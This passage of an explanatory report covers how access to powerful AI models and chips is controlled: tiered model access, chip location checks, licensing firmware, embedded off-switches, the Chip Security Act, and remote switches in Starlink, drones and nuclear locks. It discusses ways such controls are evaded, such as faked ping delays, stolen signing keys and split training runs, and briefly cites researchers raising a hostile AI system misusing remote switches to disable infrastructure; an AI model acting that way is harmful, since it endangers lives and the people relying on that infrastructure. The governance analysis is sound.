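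Anthropic has since made its process more regular. In August it expanded access through security companies and gave open-source developers $35 million of credit, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, was still for vetted partners only. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Individuals can get only the lowest, and Anthropic works with the American government to review each new organisation for the highest.

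The published criteria include the applicant's work, identity and security, and whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It can narrow or withdraw access later. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the scheme to the laws that require banks to identify customers and understand their business. The comparison is apt, although Anthropic wrote its own rules.

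Anthropic has a commercial interest in who can use the restricted models, because it sells Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws. Other companies that want to build such a product on these models can only register their interest, because the programme is not yet reviewing applications for products. Anthropic may simply be cautious about letting unknown customers reach a dangerous model through another company's software. But making competitors wait will still raise suspicion that it is protecting its own product.

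Shevlane expected the objection that hosting centralises power and gave two replies. The first is that publishing a model does not distribute power in the most important sense, because users gain the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. The second is that new technology often helps people who are already powerful. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available but mainly help the police, who have the legal right to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't decide to put the boss under AI surveillance.

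These replies weaken the case for publishing everything, but they do not make a private host accountable. Shevlane accepts this and wants governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access. But the June shutdown showed that a government can also act abruptly and on disputed evidence. The problem is worse for users outside the United States, who cannot vote for the officials who might cut them off or easily challenge the company in court.

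Shevlane suggested a central organisation that would host models from many developers and apply the same standards of access to all of them. Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body would have no product of its own to favour. But it would hold the weights of many valuable models, so it would need better security than any of the companies it replaced as host.

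## Licences, location checks and off-switches in AI chips

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can no longer stop them by closing an account or blocking a request, but the copy still needs chips to run on. A model as large as Inkling does not fit in the memory of a single AI chip, so running it takes a group of expensive machines. Few companies make AI chips, and they could build controls into the chips before selling them.

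Like export controls on chips, controls built into the chips would hinder the training of new models more than the misuse of existing ones. They would mainly affect companies and states that want many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A small gang can rent the chips it needs by the hour, so the controls would hinder it only if chip rental companies also checked their customers.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is an influential proposal for such controls. Its main idea was that a chip would not run without an operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. CNAS said versions of the technology already existed but needed hardening against sophisticated attackers. It also said the countries with access to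 these chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the controls.

Researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere were more wary. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) thought remote enforcement might be worth having only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high, because the controls could themselves threaten security and privacy and lead to abuse of power.

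| Control | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location verification | Chips with identity keys are on sale, researchers have demonstrated a prototype, and Nvidia has a monitoring tool |
| Offline licensing through firmware | A published design, which relies on security features that some current chips have |
| Off-switches built into the circuits | A published design for future chips |
| Approval of large training runs by several parties | A proposal without a prototype |

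### How many chips go astray

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual way round the rules. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

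CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats chip smuggling as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for tracking, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. The implied price of $36,000 to $50,000 a chip is plausible, but the number of chips is much less certain. The 140,000 figure matches the middle estimate in a 2025 CNAS study, whose estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

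Individual cases are better documented. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to Transformer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Such cases give a minimum, but estimating the total would require knowing what share of smuggling is discovered.

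CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites a much larger figure in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Analysts estimate that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Nvidia designed such chips to comply with the export rules and could legally sell them to China for much of that time, so the figure may include some lawful trade. CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's products would not have revealed that.

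### Checking where a chip is

Location verification usually relies on the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that no other chip has. Advanced AI chips already have such keys, which they use to prove their identity.
2. The exporter or regulator records where the chip should be.
3. A "landmark" server at a known place near that location sends the chip a message, called a ping, and starts a timer.
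4. The chip signs its reply with its key.
5. The server checks the signature and works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.
6. If that distance is too great, or no reply comes, somebody investigates.

Suppose a company in Singapore says its chips are in a local data centre. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a Singapore landmark in 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 13 milliseconds each way, or 26 in total, and no equipment could make the signal arrive sooner.

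A dishonest owner can still delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence. A reply in 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is near Singapore, but a reply in 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a slow network in Singapore. So a regulator would do better to ask owners to prove that their chips are in a permitted place than to try to prove that the chips are in a forbidden one.

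The method is much better at detecting chips moved overseas than chips moved across a nearby border. If a data centre is 150 km from the border, a landmark beside it would have to get a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out the chip being on the other side. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add delay, so a chip that is still in the data centre might fail that test unless the landmark was very close and the connection fast.

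Estimates of the accuracy of location checks vary, but all of those given here are precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while CAIS Action Fund says about 50 miles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests on rented chips in which the uncertainty was 79 km where landmarks were dense and 298 km where the nearest suitable one was farther away.

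GPS is more precise than timing checks, but its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded in 2024 that timing checks were harder to falsify and still precise enough for export controls. Researchers have since demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100. IAPS estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmarks would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the estimated value of the smuggled chips, though it excludes the cost of investigating suspicious results.

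Those investigations matter because chips may fail to respond for many innocent reasons. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and some secure data centres have no outside connection. Avellar also points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when they are probably easiest to divert. Avellar suggests starting with timing checks, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour if something looks wrong. CSET also recommends combining pings with physical inspections. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs more than to stop them.

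Location checks also depend on the chip's identity key staying secret. If an attacker copied it, another machine might respond in place of the missing chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key. In one version of the design, the chip measures its own location and reports only that it is somewhere permitted, which would reduce the loss of privacy.

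Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be providing ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on this kind of remote access, but location checks alone could not enforce it.

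These location checks report a violation but leave the chip running. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes separate hardware that would check a chip's location over the mobile network and could act against a chip that fails, so the tracking system would also serve as a remote switch.

### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, the supplier or regulator can stop a chip without finding it, by not renewing its permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version that a manufacturer could install by updating the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it:

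1. A regulator writes a licence, a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. It signs the file with a secret key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware really comes from the manufacturer.
3. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the signature is genuine, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
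4. It records the number, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice, and starts work.
5. It counts down the allowance. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under six days at two billion cycles per second. The owner can request licences by email and carry them to the machines on a storage device, so the system also works in a data centre with no internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder alternative, in which a chip whose licence has expired slows down instead of stopping.

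In 2024 Petrie estimated that a working demonstration would take about three months and that manufacturers might be able to deploy the system within a year. Nvidia's documents suggested that the H100 already had the main security features, including protection against reinstalling old firmware. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (2025) judged this protection probably too weak, in which case the scheme would need new chips.

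In 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test version of its software that removed the limit on one model. Petrie warned of the same danger for licensing, because one faulty official release could unlock every chip that accepted it. Owners could then keep their chips unlocked by declining to install a later fix.

### How long a licence should last

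The length of a licence determines both how quickly a regulator can stop a smuggled chip and how quickly a failure at the licensing authority affects honest users. Suppose chips run continuously, get a new licence only when the old one expires, and have evenly spread expiry dates. The regulator stops renewing licences for some smuggled chips. Later, the authority's computers fail for three days, and nobody can renew.

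| Licence length | Longest a smuggled chip keeps running | Average | Honest chips idle after a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 100% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 43% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 3% |

The last column understates the damage to anyone training a large model, since losing 10% of the chips can halt the whole run.

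Honest users can protect themselves from licensing outages by renewing early. If everyone replaces a 30-day licence when it has 10 days left, an outage of less than 10 days won't stop anyone's chips. But a smuggled chip will then have between 10 and 30 days left when the regulator refuses to renew its licence, so it will keep running for 20 days on average instead of 15.

These figures count only the days after the regulator acts. If the regulator takes 180 days to discover that the chips have moved, and the smuggler keeps renewing in the original buyer's name, a 7-day licence allows up to 187 days of use and a 30-day licence up to 210. Shortening the licence therefore achieves little unless the regulator also finds missing chips sooner, which is the best reason to combine licensing with location checks.

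In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of a partly used licence when it is switched off. This hinders smugglers, who have to unplug chips to ship them. But if an honest data centre lost power while the licensing authority was down, it could not restart its chips, however long their licences were. Storing spare licences on each chip would solve that problem, but smugglers could stockpile them too.

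The chip's memory may also limit how short a licence can be. Petrie thought existing chips might have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. If a chip had room for 100 and a five-year life, it would need licences of at least 18 days. A chip could avoid this limit by creating a fresh request for each licence, so it would not need a permanent record of old ones.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

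A firmware switch gives an attacker with physical access to the chip a single target. Petrie (2025) proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* to put thousands of small "security blocks" among a chip's ordinary circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and stops that operation when the block's allowance reaches zero.

To get more allowance, a block generates a random number. The owner sends the number to the authority, which signs and returns it, and the block checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, an old licence won't work. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, and chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

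Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this on each chip. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A determined state might still succeed, especially if it helped design or make the chips.

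This is still only a design. Chipmakers would have to fit the blocks into already crowded layouts, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's work. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and more years to replace older chips. Requests for new licences also require sending out about 10 kilobytes of data, which may worry the operators of data centres that normally let no data out.

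### Approval of large training runs

Licences normally control whether a chip can run at all, but a regulator could also try to restrict the computations it performs. Sastry and colleagues describe a system in which chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it. A developer would describe the planned run to the parties, who might include a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. Each party that agreed would add its digital signature, and the chips would check the signatures before starting. Locks on nuclear weapons similarly require more than one authorised person. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

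*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, how to choose the parties, or what should happen if one of them doesn't reply. If three parties must all sign and each is independently available 99% of the time, all three are available 97% of the time, so the system would block new runs for a total of about 11 days a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this to less than three hours, but a thief would then need to steal only two keys.

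The parties also need to know what they are approving. A developer may not want to reveal its methods to a government or a foreign auditor, and a leak would spread the knowledge the system was meant to restrict. To address this, Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, the technique Google's researchers used for their quantum circuit. The chips would also have to detect whether they were running the approved work. Petrie lists licences for particular models or tasks as a subject for future research.

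A developer might divide a forbidden training run into many small jobs that need no approval. One remedy would be to let chips exchange data quickly only within an authorised group, because large runs need constant communication between chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that such limits could also slow legitimate work.

Requiring several approvals makes it harder for one reckless developer or official to act alone. But it also lets any one approver overrule all the others and, as with reviewers of research papers, having many approvers would block many harmless projects. The system also would not stop an attacker who already has a trained model and only wants to run it.

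### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version at length, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad that helps verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. Periodic inspections would count, as well as pings. Companies would have to tell the department if a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or if there was evidence of tampering.

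The department would have up to two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic checks could come as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic checks. Rehman objects to these delays, and also to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide chips.

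The bill's wording on kill switches is narrower than its supporters suggest. According to CAIS Action Fund, nothing in the text may be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this an explicit prohibition, but the clause only establishes that the Act doesn't require kill switches. Chipmakers could still install them, and a later Congress could still require them.

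The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that policymakers might go on to require off-switches. It noted that the Senate bill directed officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and that the research institute RAND and CNAS had both recommended controls of this kind in 2024. An attacker who took over such a switch could disable chips in hospitals or power stations.

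The critics also cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher found a serious flaw in this access mechanism the next year, and only one commercial telephone ever used the chip. The comparison applies much better to an off-switch than to ping checks, where it is weak because they cannot read a chip's data or stop it from working.

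Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This gives the critics further reason for concern because, although the Act would not create a kill switch, at least one of its sponsors sees it as a first step towards something similar.

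The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it and other chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### What Nvidia has said and done

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that when private talks with Nvidia turned to technical details, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this".

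Foster has a stake in the matter and said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop". The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a method can work on a few chips but fail when used worldwide. Even so, the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's later actions make the association's doubts look exaggerated.

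Nvidia's opposition to switches has been more consistent. In 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about alleged backdoors, the company promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Transformer reported that Nvidia thought both switches and backdoors were bad ideas for its chips and worried about losing foreign customers' trust. That worry is reasonable on security grounds, but it is also commercial, because customers who distrust American chips may buy from Huawei. Nvidia also earns money from chips that smugglers later divert.

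On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Commerce Department. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delay and data from the servers. Nvidia had launched the tool in December 2025 as an optional way for customers to monitor their machines.

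The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate about export controls. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The rule applies to one kind of customer, so a shell company that buys chips through a distributor may escape it. The tool also covers fewer chips than smugglers are estimated to have taken to China in 2024 alone.

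Nvidia will be checking its own customers, which gives it a reason to be less strict. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers that check locations, and that a single body be responsible for tracking where each chip should be, even after several resales. Nvidia's tool could supply the data for such a system, but an independent operator would still be needed.

### Stolen keys and chips already sold

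An off-switch needs a secret key to sign licences, and that key would be an attractive target. A thief could use it to license any number of smuggled chips. Someone who destroyed every copy would eventually disable every lawfully owned chip. Backup copies protect against destruction but give thieves more chances to steal the key. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, a single stolen key would unlock only 5% of the chips.

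The cryptography could also fail. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge, and the key for checking them is wired into the chip, so nobody could replace it after delivery. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. This looks more necessary since the companies' announcement in December 2026 of weaknesses in current encryption.

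Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that a hostile AI system could misuse a remote switch to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure. Such an attack could cause large financial losses and, in some cases, endanger lives. They conclude that any switches should cover only a narrow set of uses where rapid enforcement is especially valuable.

For chips already in use, a government could require owners to install licensing firmware, or make installation a condition of a warranty or of future purchases. Honest owners would mostly comply, but a smuggler with no warranty and no plans to buy through official channels would have no reason to.

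If every new chip had a switch, chips without one would make up a shrinking share of total computing power. Petrie cites a finding by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, chips without a switch would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after 30. But those older chips could still run any model that they can run today.

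Progress in AI also reduces the number of chips an irresponsible actor needs. Developers find more efficient methods every year, and each dollar buys more computing power. If, for illustration, the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years and about 310 in five. That is far below the scale at which Petrie's design is meant to prevent unlocking, and so few chips would be much easier to smuggle.

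Sastry and colleagues note that the most capable models will probably still need very large numbers of chips, so controls can keep affecting the few developers at the frontier. But the controls gradually become less effective at restricting abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. They are weakest against specialised models, which can be dangerous in one field after relatively little training. A biological model like those Maiwald and colleagues cheaply retrained would never need enough chips to attract a regulator's attention.

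## Remote switches in drones, vehicles and weapons

Off-switches for AI chips are still mostly designs, but manufacturers have disabled or limited other products already in use. How well this worked depended largely on how much the product still relied on its manufacturer. A satellite terminal is useless without the company's satellites, but a combine harvester can work offline for long periods, and a home-made drone has no manufacturer that could disable it.

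### Starlink terminals in Russian hands

Starlink is the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Each user has a terminal, a small dish that exchanges signals with SpaceX's satellites, so the company can stop serving a terminal at any moment. It never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian forces obtained thousands of terminals through third countries. By the end of 2025 they were attaching them to drones that could strike up to 80 km behind the front, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*

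Switching off only the Russian terminals would have been difficult, because only half of Ukraine's about 200,000 terminals had arrived through official channels by autumn 2025 (Kuragina 2026, *Tethered to Starlink*). SpaceX and the Ukrainian government therefore made a "whitelist" of registered terminals and blocked all others in the country. Civilians could register with one visit to a public service centre (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*). SpaceX also cut off any terminal moving faster than 90 km/h, to stop attack drones from using Starlink.

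SpaceX blocked the unregistered Starlink terminals on 5 February 2026. A Ukrainian analyst said in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026) that Russian infantry lost track of neighbouring units and drone crews could no longer send live video. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Recaptures 400 Sq Km of Territory* (2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency and the American military command in Europe later described Russian capabilities as "temporarily yet significantly degraded". UNITED24 Media, which has Ukrainian state backing, gives the largest estimate of the land Ukraine regained, at 400 square kilometres. Other reports put it at up to 300, and the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState marked the area as contested, not liberated.

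Five days after the cut-off, Russia's own internet censor began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, listed the cut-off, the Telegram restrictions and Ukrainian counterattacks as possible reasons for Russia's slower advance that spring, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026).

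Some Ukrainian soldiers lost their connections too, because they had not promptly submitted lists of privately owned terminals (UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*). Officials updated the list only once a day, so even people who had registered might have to wait (Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*). The responsible defence ministry adviser said the vast majority had registered in time and that Ukrainian forces had no serious problems. He had a reason to play down mistakes, but no source describes a Ukrainian breakdown comparable to the Russian one.

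Russian units began to adapt within days. By 9 February they were receiving large numbers of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026). These dishes are easier to find and attack because they have to point in a fixed direction, according to an expert quoted in RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback*. Ukrainian officials also accused Russia of bribing Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals, and of threatening the families of prisoners of war to make them do so. *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces exploited this demand by tricking Russian units into revealing their positions. Many Russian drones never needed Starlink, because their pilots control them through fibre-optic cables up to 50 km long.

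Russia took longer to field a better substitute, Rassvet, its own version of Starlink. In February it had not yet launched the first 16 satellites it had built for the network. By November its forces were using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian intelligence officials cited in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). The cut-off therefore gave Ukraine a few days before Russia had a poor replacement, and about nine months before it had an early version of a good one.

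### The same limits turned on Ukraine

Ukraine's own drones could exceed the speed limit because they used Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. On 14 October 2026 those drones began losing their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

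On the first day of the speed cap, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71% below the previous month's average. One Ukrainian commander's unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones that night. A single day's count is unreliable, and some crews may have stopped flying while they worked out what was wrong, but a large effect is plausible. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that the cap halved the top speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. A drone that crosses 100 km of defended territory in 19 minutes at 320 km/h needs 38 minutes at 160 km/h, so gunners have twice as long to shoot it down.

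Ukraine's defence minister said in late October that normal speeds had returned (RFE/RL's *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*), but on 12 November President Zelensky announced that the limits were back. Later that month, two military sources said the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where they were causing heavy losses and forcing units to cancel missions (Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026)). Zelensky also said the limits were making it harder to intercept Russian drones (Scripps News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses ahead of winter* (2026)).

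Nobody has publicly established who imposed the limits. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. Musk denies responsibility and says the American government decides how Ukraine uses Starshield. According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue. The dispute was still open on 2 December, when *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that NATO could not tell who had imposed the limits either.

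Ukraine has found it harder to adapt than Russia did because it depends more on the service. Kuragina expects an independent satellite network to take years, and thinks the most realistic alternative is a mix of other radio links and autonomous drones. If that happens, the use of a switch will have encouraged a customer to build drones that no one can disable remotely.

### Stolen harvesters

A harvester depends much less on its maker, but a dealer or manufacturer may still be able to send it commands. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol, according to Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and their GPS units transmitted the route. The thieves could not start the harvesters because someone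 had locked the machines remotely.

The evidence that farm vehicles stolen by Russia in Ukraine were remotely disabled is thin. Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report relied on an unnamed contact in Melitopol, and later accounts such as DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) relied on CNN. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credited Agrotek with disabling the machines, but The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022) noted that the reports did not identify who had done it.

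No report mentions an honest farmer losing the use of a machine, which is unsurprising because the dealer had a short list of stolen equipment and did not have to guess who was using it. The lock made the stolen machines less useful to the thieves but did not get any of them back. By the time of CNN's report, a few weeks after the thefts began, the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. The contact pointed out that they could also sell the harvesters for parts.

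### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used software updates to limit where its drones could fly. From 2013 it gave them a list of restricted zones, beginning with airports. Each drone compared its GPS position with the list and would not take off or fly inside a zone. This worked without a connection, but new zones took effect only after the drone was updated. DJI added central Washington after an off-duty government employee crashed one of its drones on the White House lawn in January 2015. In 2017 it reportedly added large parts of Iraq and Syria, where the Islamic State group was dropping grenades from small drones.

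These zones stopped mostly careless hobbyists. People who wanted to avoid them could keep old software or buy modifications, which sellers were openly advertising by 2017. Islamic State also built its own drones. Police, firefighters and commercial pilots had to ask DJI to unlock a zone even when the aviation authorities had approved the flight.

A zone also restricts both armies when they fly the same drone in the same place. In March 2022 Ukraine asked DJI to block the drones that Russian troops were using. DJI replied that it could restrict flights over Ukraine, but that the restriction would apply to every DJI drone there, including those that Ukrainians were using to defend themselves. The company suspended business in both countries the following month, but both armies kept buying its drones through resellers.

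In January 2025 DJI replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as it had begun to do in Europe a year earlier. The company argued that it had adopted the zones voluntarily, before regulators had their own rules and tools. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, disagreed and thought automatic limits had contributed significantly to air safety. Four days before the announcement, a small DJI drone had torn a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The old system was still running at the time, so it evidently didn't prevent every dangerous flight. But its removal shows that a manufacturer can easily withdraw a limit it adopted voluntarily.

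### Spare parts

A supplier can also disable a complicated machine slowly by refusing to maintain it. The United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution and then cut off the spare parts. Iran kept a dwindling number flying for about four decades by taking parts from other F-14s and smuggling or making what it could. The embargo seriously weakened the fleet, but it took years and never grounded every aircraft. Cutting off parts would achieve even less against a cheap one-way attack drone, which is used once and needs no repairs.

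### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, keeps a nuclear weapon locked until somebody enters a code, whereas the switches described so far leave a product working until somebody intervenes. The American government developed these locks after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in NATO's forces.

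In outline, a modern PAL works like this:

1. The lock interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs in order to arm. Designers place it deep inside the weapon, so that removing it is likely to ruin other essential parts.
2. The military command keeps the code away from the weapon.
3. If the president authorises an attack, the command sends the code to the crew, and two people enter it together.
4. The correct code completes the circuit. The crew still has to carry out the normal steps for launching or dropping the weapon.
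5. After a small number of wrong codes, the lock disables the weapon, which then has to go back to specialists.

The limit on wrong guesses matters as much as the length of the code. If a lock takes a six-digit code and allows ten attempts, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Without the limit, the thief would eventually succeed. Blocking radio signals would not help the thief, because the weapon is already locked.

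Even this kind of lock mainly delays a capable state. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow held the codes. Ukraine had a missile industry and might eventually have replaced the locks, but it had given up the warheads by 1996, so how long that would have taken is unknown.

### Why armed forces accept some locks and not others

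Specialists in nuclear command call the difficulty the "always/never" problem, because a weapon should always work when the right person orders it and never otherwise. A lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it also makes the weapon more likely to fail when it is needed. American commanders disagreed about this trade-off even for nuclear weapons. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, worried that a Soviet attack might kill the people who held the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the command kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy had no such locks on its submarines' missiles until the 1990s, partly because a submerged submarine may be unable to receive a code.

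Portable anti-aircraft missiles are a harder case. The CIA supplied more than 2,000 American Stingers to Afghan fighters from 1986, then spent much of the 1990s trying to buy back the unfired missiles. In November 2002 attackers in Kenya fired two Soviet-designed missiles at an Israeli airliner and narrowly missed. People have since proposed missiles that need a code, work only in a certain region, or stop working when a special battery expires. In 2014, after Islamic State captured American equipment in Iraq, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued for building kill switches into weapons more generally.

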